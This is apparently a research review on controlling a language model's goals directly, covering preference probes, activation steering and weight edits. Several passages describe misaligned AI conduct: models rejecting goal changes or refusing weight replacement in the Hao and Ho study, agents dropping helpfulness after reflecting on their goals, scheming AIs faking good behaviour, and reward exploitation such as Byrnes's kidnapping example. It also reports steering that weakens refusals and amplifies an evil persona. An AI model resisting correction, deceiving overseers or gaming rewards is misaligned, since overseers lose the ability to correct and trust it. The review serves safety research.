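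Herd compares this to teaching an alien about kindness without a shared language. A teacher who could only show examples might leave the alien with a related but wrong idea, such as a disapproving notion of charity, while one who could read the alien's mind could wait until it thought of kindness and then signal "that!" He also expects selected goals to draw on better concepts, because a system that learns by prediction gets detailed information about what happened, while reinforcement learning supplies only a single number, the reward.

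The family includes two other proposals. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, suggested finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a future AI and turning it into a very strong desire. The other is to state a language-model agent's goal in ordinary words in its prompt. Prompting changes only the model's input and relies on training for the right response, so it is not direct control.

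All three depend on good timing. The AI must have learned the concept, but must not yet be able to resist having its goal changed. Herd thinks developers could manage this because deep networks learn at a fairly predictable rate.

The contrast with reinforcement learning may be less sharp than Herd suggests. One commenter pointed out that, on one theory of how training from human feedback works, it too selects goals from what a model already knows. Marks and colleagues' view that post-training mostly refines a character learned in pretraining also supports this. Herd accepts that constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, selects goals from learned knowledge in one sense, but he doesn't count it among the methods that set goals directly because reinforcement learning does the selecting. If the commenter is right, both approaches select from the same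 concepts, and the advantage of direct selection would be precision.

### Shaping desires too much or too little

Byrnes has grown more pessimistic about his own proposal. His reasons concern a type of AI that nobody has built yet, in which one learning process updates beliefs and another updates desires. For example, a person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief, while a person who enjoys a new activity gains a desire to do it again.

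The process that updates an AI's desires pushes them ever closer to whatever earns reward. If the reward has flaws, the AI learns to exploit them. In Byrnes's example, an AI that earns reward from human feedback might force people to give it good ratings by kidnapping their families. Engineers could avoid this by inserting a desire by hand and then preventing it from changing.

That creates the opposite problem. The AI has to keep learning about the world, and its concepts shift as it learns. Suppose engineers have fixed "human flourishing" as its goal, and it then considers a new technology that fits some of the concept's associations and violates others. A person would decide by consulting their own moral feelings, which is why people find that "human flourishing" seems to extend naturally to new cases. An AI without those feelings would have only a loose set of associations to go on, and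 Byrnes expects it to make blatant mistakes. He has no solution to this dilemma.

One reader objected that current language models already judge unfamiliar moral questions quite well. Byrnes agreed that today's models are basically fine, but he thinks this is because they learned by imitating people. He expects reinforcement learning to become a bigger influence and imitation a smaller one.

The dilemma also applies to direct control of language models. To protect a goal from a flawed reward, engineers have to shield it from later training. But if the rest of the model keeps learning, the concept the goal relies on can still change in meaning.

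### Carlsmith's alternative

Carlsmith agrees that developers cannot test the decisive cases, but his plan does not depend on setting motives directly. It has four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it is not faking good behaviour on those inputs.
3. Study how AIs generalise between different kinds of safe input, until there is good reason to expect that this one will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs.
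4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour on the dangerous inputs.

He illustrates the third step with a deliberately silly example. An AI could do many tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power. Its developers need to be sure it will not press the button when it first meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could train it not to press the button with other people, leaving fans of a few other teams out of the training. If it behaved well when it first met each of those groups, it would probably behave well with Dolphins fans too, provided it was not trying to mislead anyone. Carlsmith acknowledges, however, that a real chance to seize power may differ from every safe test in ways that matter.

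The second step worries him most, because a scheming AI will try to behave exactly like a safe one. Tools for reading a model's internals would help, but he doubts they will reveal everything. Full understanding may be too much work, and a superhuman AI may use concepts that people cannot grasp. He offers the four steps as a way to divide up the problem, not as a solution.

A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that safety depends mainly on an AI's motivation to reject rogue options, not on whether it wants the same long-term outcomes as people. This motivation would not have to be human-like. If so, direct control also becomes easier, because engineers would need to set a firm disposition against certain actions but would not have to instil human values.

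Carlsmith's plan shows that the argument for direct control is missing a step. Developers might learn to predict the result of the most important test even if they cannot run it. The argument that they must set the goal directly therefore also has to assume that such predictions will be too unreliable and that write access will do better.

### Whether a directly set goal would last

Evidence that learned preferences are unstable shows that training is not enough, but not that a goal set by hand would be more stable. Both would depend on the same network, and the same changes could disturb either. Developers would also need to know how the new goal would affect behaviour in situations that they cannot safely test. Reliable read access to the model's internals might let them predict this, but it would be just as useful for checking a goal that came from training.

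Further training is one threat to a preference set by hand. Engineers identify the direction for a concept in the network as it is now, and if training later changes how the network represents that concept, the old direction may no longer match it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, further fine-tuning weakened even the steadiest preferences, and one set by hand could be just as vulnerable.

The model's own reasoning could also undermine its good goals. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) call a property reflectively stable if an AI would preserve it when able to modify itself. They describe how an AI whose good goals lack this stability could lose them just by becoming a better planner.

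An agent working on a long task has goals at several levels. For example, it might look for a faulty line of code to fix a program, and fix the program to be helpful. A good planner notices when an approach is failing and returns to a higher-level goal. Ideally, it reconsiders a goal whenever doing so would change what it does next. But this rule also applies to the highest goal. If the agent would give up on being helpful after reconsidering that goal, the rule will lead it to do so, while a worse planner might never reconsider the goal at all.

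Lucassen and colleagues looked for early signs of this in two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They told the models to start solving quadratic equations by factoring, and asked them at intervals whether they should change their approach. GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5-turbo, became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched to the quadratic formula, roughly as the rule predicts. The equations were supposed to be ones that do not factor, but two of the paper's examples factor easily, so in some cases there may have been no good reason to switch.

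The researchers also asked the models to choose between cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4's choices contained fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, with all six prompts they used. They take this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to abandon unstable preferences after considering them. But removing a cycle among cards helps a player win a game with a clear objective, which is very different from giving up a safe goal.

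Herd expects future agents to examine their goals during ordinary work. An agent that finishes a subtask has to recall what the subtask was for, and the same habit could lead it to ask why it follows instructions at all. It would have no clear answer from training, because a model's highest goals are only implicit in its weights. The agent might decide that it should do what its developers intended, or that being helpful means only acting on whatever text came earlier in the conversation. It might also rank its goals and protect that ranking from change, which would be good or bad depending on the ranking.

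A model that scrutinizes its goals in this way might reject one set from outside. Herd imagines an agent that notices a script repeatedly inserting a goal into its reasoning, and rejects the goal as attempted mind control. A model that could detect a steering vector might react the same way. This is speculative, and Herd's only trial was a long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, which needed a lot of prodding to reason about its goals in depth. The model did come up, partly on its own, with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.

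As Byrnes notes, an agent that wants some future outcome will usually also try to keep wanting it, because losing the desire would make the outcome less likely. This would help preserve a goal that engineers had set correctly, but also make a mistaken one harder to fix. A model that already had a goal might resist even the first attempt to replace it.

How strongly a model objects to such changes seems to depend partly on what it identifies with. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of five open-weight models to identify with different things, including their weights, their goal and their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes or value judgements. They then described a maintainer who proposed to replace one of these things, and asked the model whether it approved.

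Models that identified with their goal rejected a new goal 8 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that identified with their preferences rejected new preferences 24 points more often, and those that identified with their weights refused to have them replaced and deleted 45 points more often. The models often grew more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with, so they had not become more protective in general. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the models had no way to resist a real change. Developers could perhaps help a directly set goal survive by teaching the model to identify with it, but they would then be relying on training again.

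So far, models that rewrite their own instructions have tended to keep familiar values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation) and tools to rewrite and test it. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models, and these values persisted through more than 100 revisions in the longest run. The study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models' weights also stayed the same, so any stability in the results comes from values that training had already supplied.

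## Finding an internal preference signal and changing it

Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search depends on engineers being able to find a goal inside a network and overwrite it. Researchers first came close to doing this in a small network that solves mazes. Later work applied similar methods to language models to look for the signals behind their choices between tasks and between values.

### The maze-solving network

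*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the researchers placed the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. It had learned both goals because nothing in training had separated them.

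Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked. Using three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them.

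About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each of which works like a coarse 16 × 16 map of the maze. The researchers looked at these and found 11 channels whose high values sat where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they ran it on one maze but replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's move mainly by encoding the cheese's position, though they carry a little other information too.

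The researchers then chose a spot on one of these maps and set the activation there to +5.5. This changed one number out of 32,768, with no retraining. The network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the cheese.

To measure how well this worked for different targets, they calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of making the right move at each of the n steps to the target. P is a kind of average probability per step, which makes long and short routes comparable. Across all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are lower than they may sound. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Targets far from the usual path to the top-right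 corner were the hardest to reach.

Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found.

They also tried steering with a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the network there, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

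These edits may not have changed the network's goal of reaching the cheese, only its information about where the cheese was. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and editing a channel made the network act as if the cheese had moved. Changing what a model prefers requires editing a signal for how good an option is, not just one for where it is.

### Fitting a preference vector

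Gilg and colleagues looked for an internal preference signal in two open-weight language models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests that models usually refuse. They estimated a utility for each task from the models' choices between pairs of tasks.

Their linear probe has this form:

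predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the activation at the token that marks the end of the user's message, w is the preference vector and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries of w and x and adding the results. The researchers used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to adjust its settings and the last 1,000 to test it.

On tasks it had not seen, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a harder test, the probe was trained without any tasks from one topic, such as coding or fiction, and then predicted the utilities of those tasks. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

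A probe could do well on these tests without finding anything like a preference. If a model usually picks coding over harmful requests, any representation that distinguishes the two will help predict its choices. To check for this, the researchers fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents a passage's content as a list of numbers. These numbers describe the task but do not come from the model that makes the choice. The probes on the models' own activations predicted utilities better, especially on topics left out of the fitting. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers fitted the encoder's probe to the same utilities, so it may have picked up some information about value as well as content.

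Stronger evidence comes from holding the task fixed and changing what the model prefers. When a prompt said "you adore cheese", or the opposite, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices. Across a range of subjects, the correlation between the two was about 0.95 on the affected tasks. In a subtler test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence so that the character either loved or hated a certain subject. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much this changed the probe's score. The task about that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. These results would not be expected if the probe only detected a task's topic.

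However, the vector may represent something broader than liking a task. Although the researchers had fitted the probe only to choices between tasks, it also scored true statements higher than false ones in both models.

### Steering the choice between two tasks

To test whether the vector could change a choice, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt with two tasks, A and B. At layer 23, they added the vector to the activations for every token of task A and subtracted it from those for task B. They expressed the strength, c, as a fraction of the average length of an activation at that layer.

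For example, suppose the average length is 100. At c = +0.06, the experimenter adds a vector of length 6, pointing towards higher utility, to each token of task A and subtracts it from each token of task B. At c = −0.06, the experimenter subtracts the vector from task A's tokens and adds it to task B's, which pushes task A towards lower utility. The prompt stays the same.

Across 150 pairs of tasks, each shown in both orders, Gemma's chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. These figures exclude trials in which Gemma made no choice. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the result. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

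Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, steering against one could stop the model from choosing it, but steering toward one made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 pairs included a task they had also used to select the layer. An independent test might therefore find a somewhat smaller effect, but a swing from 1% to 99% is too large for these choices to explain.

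This is the clearest case so far of researchers finding a preference signal in a language model and using it to control what the model chooses. But the experimenters had to mark the option to favour every time. They did not give Gemma a lasting preference, such as one for honest work over dishonest work. To make Gemma consistently choose honest work with this method, someone would have to recognise the honest option in each new situation and steer its tokens, but the model was supposed to make that judgement itself.

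### Why reading and steering work at different layers

The probe read utilities best at layer 32, but steering worked only between about layers 17 and 26, and worked best at 23. Another experiment on Gemma suggests why. The researchers showed the model the same two tasks in opposite orders, then copied the activation at the end-of-message token from one run into the other. Copying it at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed the model's choice more than half the time. Copying it before layer 25 or after layer 34 had almost no effect.

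This fits a process in which the model first evaluates each task at the task's own tokens, then gathers the results at the end of the message, where later layers use them to produce the answer. Steering the task tokens has to happen before the results are gathered. By layer 35, a probe can still read the utility at the end-of-message token, but the answer no longer depends on that token. An engineer who chose a layer because a probe reads it accurately could therefore be editing a signal that no longer affects the answer.

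The researchers also removed the vector by subtracting, at each token, the part of the activation that lay along it. Gemma still made the same choice as before in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the vector at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices. If Gemma's choices depended on the vector alone, they should have become erratic when it was removed.

The vector is enough to change a choice, but the model can choose normally without it. This is most likely because Gemma computes its choices in many directions at once, much as the maze network tracked the cheese in several ways. This weakens the case for using the vector as a safety check, because a preference could affect behaviour through directions the probe does not cover. It also means an engineer cannot delete a preference by erasing this one direction.

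Steering failed in Qwen, so the causal result so far covers only Gemma. The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, yet the largest change in the chance of choosing a task was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma at the same steering strength. Much stronger steering did not help. The test was a small pilot with ten pairs and six layers, so a better method might succeed. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and other research has found that adding a single vector has weaker effects in such models.

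### One vector and many personas

All the probes so far came from the default Assistant. Gilg and colleagues then prompted Gemma to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and the evil persona.

One test of the evil persona's effect on the probe used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless task on the same topic. The model was given a ready-made reply to each task, and the probe scored the task at the end of the reply. Under the Assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe rated harmful tasks lower in both cases, so the changed wording of the conversation does not seem to explain the reversal. Harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, the gap shrank under the evil persona but did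 not reverse.

The vector also carried some information about what other personas would choose. A probe fitted to the Assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24. This is a poor prediction, but better than using the Assistant's own utilities, which correlate with the evil persona's at −0.15. Fitting the probe to four personas instead of one, with the same total of 2,000 tasks, raised the average correlation for a persona left out of the fitting from 0.49 to 0.71.

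Steering transferred much better than prediction did. Steering with the Assistant's vector raised the average chance that the six personas would choose the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95. It could even make the evil persona choose harmless tasks over harmful ones. This is evidence against the vector simply making a model follow its persona instructions more closely, since that would have pushed the evil persona towards harm.

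Open-ended conversation has no pair of options to mark, so the researchers added the vector throughout. This tended to amplify whichever persona was active. When asked under the evil prompt what makes a meaningful life, the model without steering declined to play the part and talked about connection, growth and contribution, while the steered model praised betrayal and slow downfalls. On questions of this kind, steering raised the evil persona's score for evilness, as judged by a language model, from 3.14 to 4.9. The Assistant's score stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. Adding the vector also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests.

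In these results, the vector seems to represent what is good from the current persona's point of view. Turning it up strengthens that point of view but doesn't determine what it is, so the same intervention that suits a helpful assistant would make a malicious character worse. An engineer who wants one fixed preference setting would therefore have to control the persona as well.

Personas that come from training may be harder still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist and found that the Assistant's probe was almost useless for predicting its utilities (r = −0.10). A probe fitted to the sadist did no better on the Assistant (r = 0.05). In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, the Assistant's probe partly carried over to 11 characters that another team had trained into the model's weights. The difference could come from the model, its size or the kind of fine-tuning, but in the sadist's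 case, the old direction no longer predicted the model's utilities after further training.

### Steering trade-offs between named values

Researchers can also look for directions that represent values, such as honesty or privacy, instead of the overall appeal of an option. An engineer could then try to change a model's priorities without marking an option in each prompt.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found directions of this kind for five moral concerns, including care and loyalty, and shifted models' moral judgements by steering along them. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, studied ten values in six models. Steering changed how the models judged events and made decisions, but not how they interpreted abstract descriptions of the values. The steering seems to have changed how much weight the models gave a value, but not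 what they took it to mean.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied what happens when values conflict. They wrote requests that each put two of ten values in conflict. In one request, a user wants instructions for knocking down a wasp nest tonight, so helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. The difference between the two scores, called the margin, shows which value the response preserved better and by how much.

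They could have fitted a separate direction for every pair of values, but they wanted to know whether the pairs shared a common structure. In the simplest version of their method, all conflicts use one axis in the model's activations, and each value has a single number, its loading, on that axis. The predicted margin between values i and j is

m = (λᵢ − λⱼ) × z

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the two loadings and z is the position of the current activation on the shared axis. The researchers first fit a direction for each pair in their data, then find the axis that best summarises those directions, and finally choose loadings whose differences match them.

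Suppose, for example, that the loading for avoiding harm is 0.9 above the one for helpfulness and 0.2 above the one for honesty. The loading for honesty must then be 0.7 above the one for helpfulness. Researchers can use this difference to predict the outcome of conflicts between honesty and helpfulness, even if they have no data on that pair.

Such predictions worked moderately well. The researchers told each of five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which value should take priority and tried to detect responses that violated that priority. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random violation above a random acceptable response, where guessing scores 0.5. The average AUROC for pairs left out of the fitting ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across the models. It was higher for conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy than for conflicts between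 two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

The signal also appeared before the model wrote anything. With some labelled examples of the conflict in question, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that used only the text. This supports using internal readings as a warning system, but the text classifier only counted words and pairs of words, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

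For steering, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and intervened at layer 12. They did not add a fixed amount to each activation but set its position along the chosen direction to a fixed value:

new activation = old activation + (α − u · old activation) × u

Here u is a direction of length 1 and α is the position along it that the researchers want. If u is (1, 0) and α is 5, old activations of (3, 4) and (−2, 4) both become (5, 4). The intervention overrides whatever the model had computed along that direction, so it is closer to setting a preference than nudging one.

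They compared responses with the direction set strongly towards one value and then strongly towards the other. Without using any data from the pair they were steering, they changed the margin by an average of 42.8 points across eight pairs of values, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to the pair itself changed it by 59.0 points and random directions by 3.2. Random directions had some large individual effects despite their small average. The researchers tested only about 20 requests per pair, and they had also used some of those requests to choose the layer and strength.

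Unlike the experiment with pairs of tasks, this one didn't need anyone to mark the preferred option. When Che and Wu applied each pair's direction to the other nine pairs, the margin moved by more than 10 points the right way in 86% of comparisons. A single shared axis worked as well as directions made for each pair, so the experiment does not show that a model has ten values that engineers can adjust separately. The axis seems to run roughly from doing what the user asks to protecting people from the consequences. Moving a model along it would raise several protective values together, but would give much less control over which of them takes priority when they conflict.

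The method can even push a model's preferences in the wrong direction. In an earlier set of ten pairs of values, privacy and fairness each appeared in only one conflict, so their loadings rested on very little evidence. When the researchers used those loadings to predict new conflicts, they got the order of honesty and privacy backwards, and also that of fairness and privacy. In Qwen2.5-14B, the honesty–privacy error persisted in 88% of fits to resampled requests. Adding six more pairs made the predictions more reliable. A developer could correct such an error by testing the model's behaviour, but direct control was supposed to make that testing less important.

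### Training small controllers inside a frozen model

In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues train small controllers at the components their causal tests identify, rather than relying on a single preference direction.

Each test compares the model's normal run with one in which a component contributes nothing:

effect = preference score in the normal run − preference score without the component

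A positive effect means that the component supports the preference, and a negative one means that it works against it. One of their test preferences is that a model should answer from a document it has been given, even when the document contradicts what it learned in training. In one case, a document falsely stated that the company Kering owns Arsenal Football Club. Llama-3-8B answered "Kering", as the test required. Yet one of its layers lowered the score for that answer by 6.8 points, while another raised it by 1.8. (Each figure comes from a separate run, and the effects do not add up to the final score.)

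Such opposition was common. In 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer raised the score by more than 0.5 and another lowered it by more than 0.5. Training with DPO reversed the average effect of 8 of the model's 32 layers, but 11 layers still worked against the preference on average. The computation behind the old behaviour may remain even when training improves behaviour, so developers have a reason to look inside a model as well as test it.

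The controllers act on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word position to another. In the simplest design, each controller adds a learned vector to a head's output. They are trained with a form of the DPO objective. For questions with documents, the researchers used eight heads, 1,024 adjustable numbers and 240 training pairs.

Measuring the components first helped. The researchers compared the heads they chose from these measurements with three random sets, on document questions and on summaries of Reddit posts, using two models for each task. Controllers on the measured heads beat the best random set every time, by 4 to 13 percentage points. But a simpler method, which picked heads by how well probes could read the preference from them, did better in one of the four comparisons. When the preference was for positive film reviews, controllers on the measured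 heads were weaker in one model than those on one of the random sets. Knowing which components affect a preference helps in choosing where to intervene, but it does not reliably identify the best place.

The main results compare the controllers with DPO and two other methods that train interventions on activations, BiPO and LoReFT. For document questions, the table gives the percentage of responses that contain the answer from the document, followed by the percentage that contain only that answer. For summaries, it shows how often a language model preferred the summary to one written by a person. "Prompt only" means the controllers act while the model reads the prompt, and "throughout" means they also act while it writes.

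| Version | Llama-3-8B, documents | Qwen2-7B, documents | GPT-J-6B, summaries | LION-Llama-3-8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 / 3.7 | 39.3 / 0.2 | 44.4 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 / 44.0 | 79.3 / 3.9 | 62.1 | 84.7 |
| BiPO | 82.0 / 70.8 | 84.9 / 75.2 | 51.9 | 78.0 |
| LoReFT | 83.0 / 52.1 | 89.9 / 77.3 | 47.1 | 67.5 |
| Controllers, prompt only | 82.5 / 64.7 | 66.8 / 25.0 | 52.8 | 82.8 |
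| Controllers, throughout | 81.9 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 16.3 | 61.7 | 79.1 |
| DPO plus controllers, throughout | 88.9 / 48.0 | 89.3 / 39.8 | 68.6 | 85.6 |

The controllers came close to DPO in several columns, with a tiny fraction of the trainable parameters. On GPT-J's summaries, the difference was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. No method was best everywhere, and BiPO and LoReFT gave far more exact answers than the controllers on Qwen2-7B. The comparison with DPO is also loose, because the researchers used DPO models that other teams had already released, trained on different data.

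The results depended on when the controllers acted. When they acted throughout, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer 81.9% of the time but always added other text. When they acted only on the prompt, 64.7% of its responses contained the right answer and nothing else. A model can therefore score well on one aspect of a preference while failing completely on another.

The last row of the table shows controllers trained on the starting model and then moved to the DPO model, with only their strength adjusted. The controllers raised the score on GPT-J's summaries by 6.5 points over DPO alone. LION's gain of 0.9 points could be due to chance. Controllers fitted to one version of a model can therefore still work after further training, at least when both versions are aimed at the same preference. This result is more encouraging than the one for the fine-tuned sadist, whose training was meant to reverse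 the model's preferences.

The preferences in these tests are also much easier to control than a goal. The starting models could already answer from a document, write a positive review or summarise a post, and the controllers made them do so more often. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a way to bring out behaviour that a model can already produce. They did not test whether a controller could keep an agent pursuing a goal over a long task, or in situations unlike the controller's training pairs.

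## Steering and editing a finished model

Experimenters could switch Gemma's choice between two tasks, but each time they had to mark which task it should favour. Developers usually want something broader, a model that tells the truth, stays in its role as an assistant and refuses dangerous requests, whatever the conversation is about. Training currently produces this behaviour. Several groups have tried to produce or restore it in a finished model by steering its activations or rewriting a small part of its weights.

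### Constant steering and steering with a threshold

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could keep a model honest when its instructions told it to lie. In each test, a system prompt gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The person affected then asked about the mistake. One version of the prompt ended by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other by telling it to deflect. Similar tests for compassion used emotionally difficult messages and prompts that told the model to be dismissive.

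To find a direction for honesty, the researchers collected Llama-3.3-70B's activations on 50 pairs of honest and dishonest answers and fitted a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives a direction u of length 1 and a threshold t, the point along u where its output changes from dishonest to honest. The position p of a token is how far its activation extends along u.

Constant steering adds the same vector to every token, honest or not. The two newer methods change a token only if p is below t. One of them, steer-to-target, moves the token to a fixed position s along u, with the same formula that Che and Wu used. The other, steer-to-mirror, makes the push proportional to how far the token falls short:

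new activation = old activation + 2α(t − p) × u

At α = 1, the token ends up as far above the threshold as it was below it.

Suppose u is (1, 0), t is 2, and two activations are (1, 4) and (3, 4). Constant steering with a push of 4 moves them to (5, 4) and (7, 4). Steer-to-target with s = 5 moves the first to (5, 4), and steer-to-mirror with α = 1 moves it to (3, 4). The last two methods leave the second activation unchanged.

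The settings that worked best were much more forceful than this. Steer-to-mirror used α = 4 for honesty, and steer-to-target aimed 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. (That standard deviation comes from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do.)

A language model assigned the table's honesty and compassion scores on a scale from 0 to 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and its two columns show how much general knowledge the steered model could still use under each kind of steering.

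| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Compassion | MMLU, honesty steering | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 82.2 (unsteered) | 82.2 (unsteered) |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | – | – |
| Malicious prompt, constant steering | 75 | 78 | about 69 | about 75 |
| Malicious prompt, steer-to-target | 77 | 75 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Malicious prompt, steer-to-mirror | 62 | 71 | 78.9 | 82.1 |

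All three methods undid most of the damage from the malicious prompt. Steer-to-mirror restored the least honesty but preserved the most knowledge. Steer-to-target lost 16 points on MMLU because, in Llama, tokens in ordinary exam questions often fall below the honesty threshold, so the method steered text that needed no correction. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, steer-to-target preserved capabilities, but constant steering restored more honesty (80) than steer-to-target (66) or steer-to-mirror (54). The researchers seem to have chosen layers and strengths using the same prompts they report results on, so all these scores are probably a little high.

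Much of the effect came from changing how the model processed its instructions. When the researchers steered only the tokens that Llama wrote, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Steering the prompt as well probably weakens the instruction to lie before the model starts its answer. This is useful against a malicious prompt, but it falls short of a general commitment to honesty.

Constant steering also made replies more repetitive as conversations went on. When a steered Llama spent ten turns comforting a distressed user, the share of four-word sequences it repeated within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18%. With steer-to-mirror, the share stayed flat.

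The honesty direction also worked in settings that the researchers had not used to find it. On MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with steer-to-target and 75.5% with steer-to-mirror. In a version of the game Among Us, where two impostors must lie to the other players to win, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and 80% with steer-to-mirror. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably harms the model's abilities. Their MMLU result contradicts that for steer-to-target, so the 80% figure is safer evidence of honesty's effect.

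In the test most relevant to direct control, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then steered it with the honesty direction from the original model. Fine-tuning had lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with steer-to-target and 74.6% with steer-to-mirror. A direction from a trusted model can therefore still work after at least some later training, unlike the preference vector that failed in the fine-tuned sadist. But fine-tuning had also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

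### Capping activations along the Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that marks a model's whole default character, rather than a single trait such as honesty or compassion. They compared activations from open-weight models playing hundreds of roles with activations from the same models answering as the ordinary Assistant. The difference between the two averages is the Assistant axis. A model's activations are further along this axis when it acts as the usual helpful assistant than when it plays a ghost or a hermit.

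Activation capping sets a limit τ on how far a model can drift from the Assistant's end of the axis. If u is the axis and p is the current position along it, the rule is

new activation = old activation + max(τ − p, 0) × u

With u = (1, 0) and τ = 2, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (2, 4), and (3, 4) doesn't change. The rule resembles steer-to-target, except that it moves an activation only as far as the limit. Lu and colleagues set the limit within the range they observed in normal use.

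Capping several layers at once in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B roughly halved harmful replies to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. It caused little or no loss on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction following.

The preference vector strengthens whichever persona is active. Capping addresses this problem by keeping the model close to one persona, but post-training decides what that persona is like. If training had produced an Assistant with a bad disposition, capping would hold the model to it just as firmly. Capping is therefore a good example of the repair claim, but it gives the source claim almost no support.

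### What greater strength costs

Anyone who steers a model has to decide how strongly to steer it. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an account of the downsides of stronger interventions, covering both steering and fine-tuning.

Many of the steps inside a language model have the form output = W × input + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a fixed list of numbers. If m is the strength of an intervention, one formula covers all the cases:

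output = (W + m ΔW) × input + (b + m Δb)

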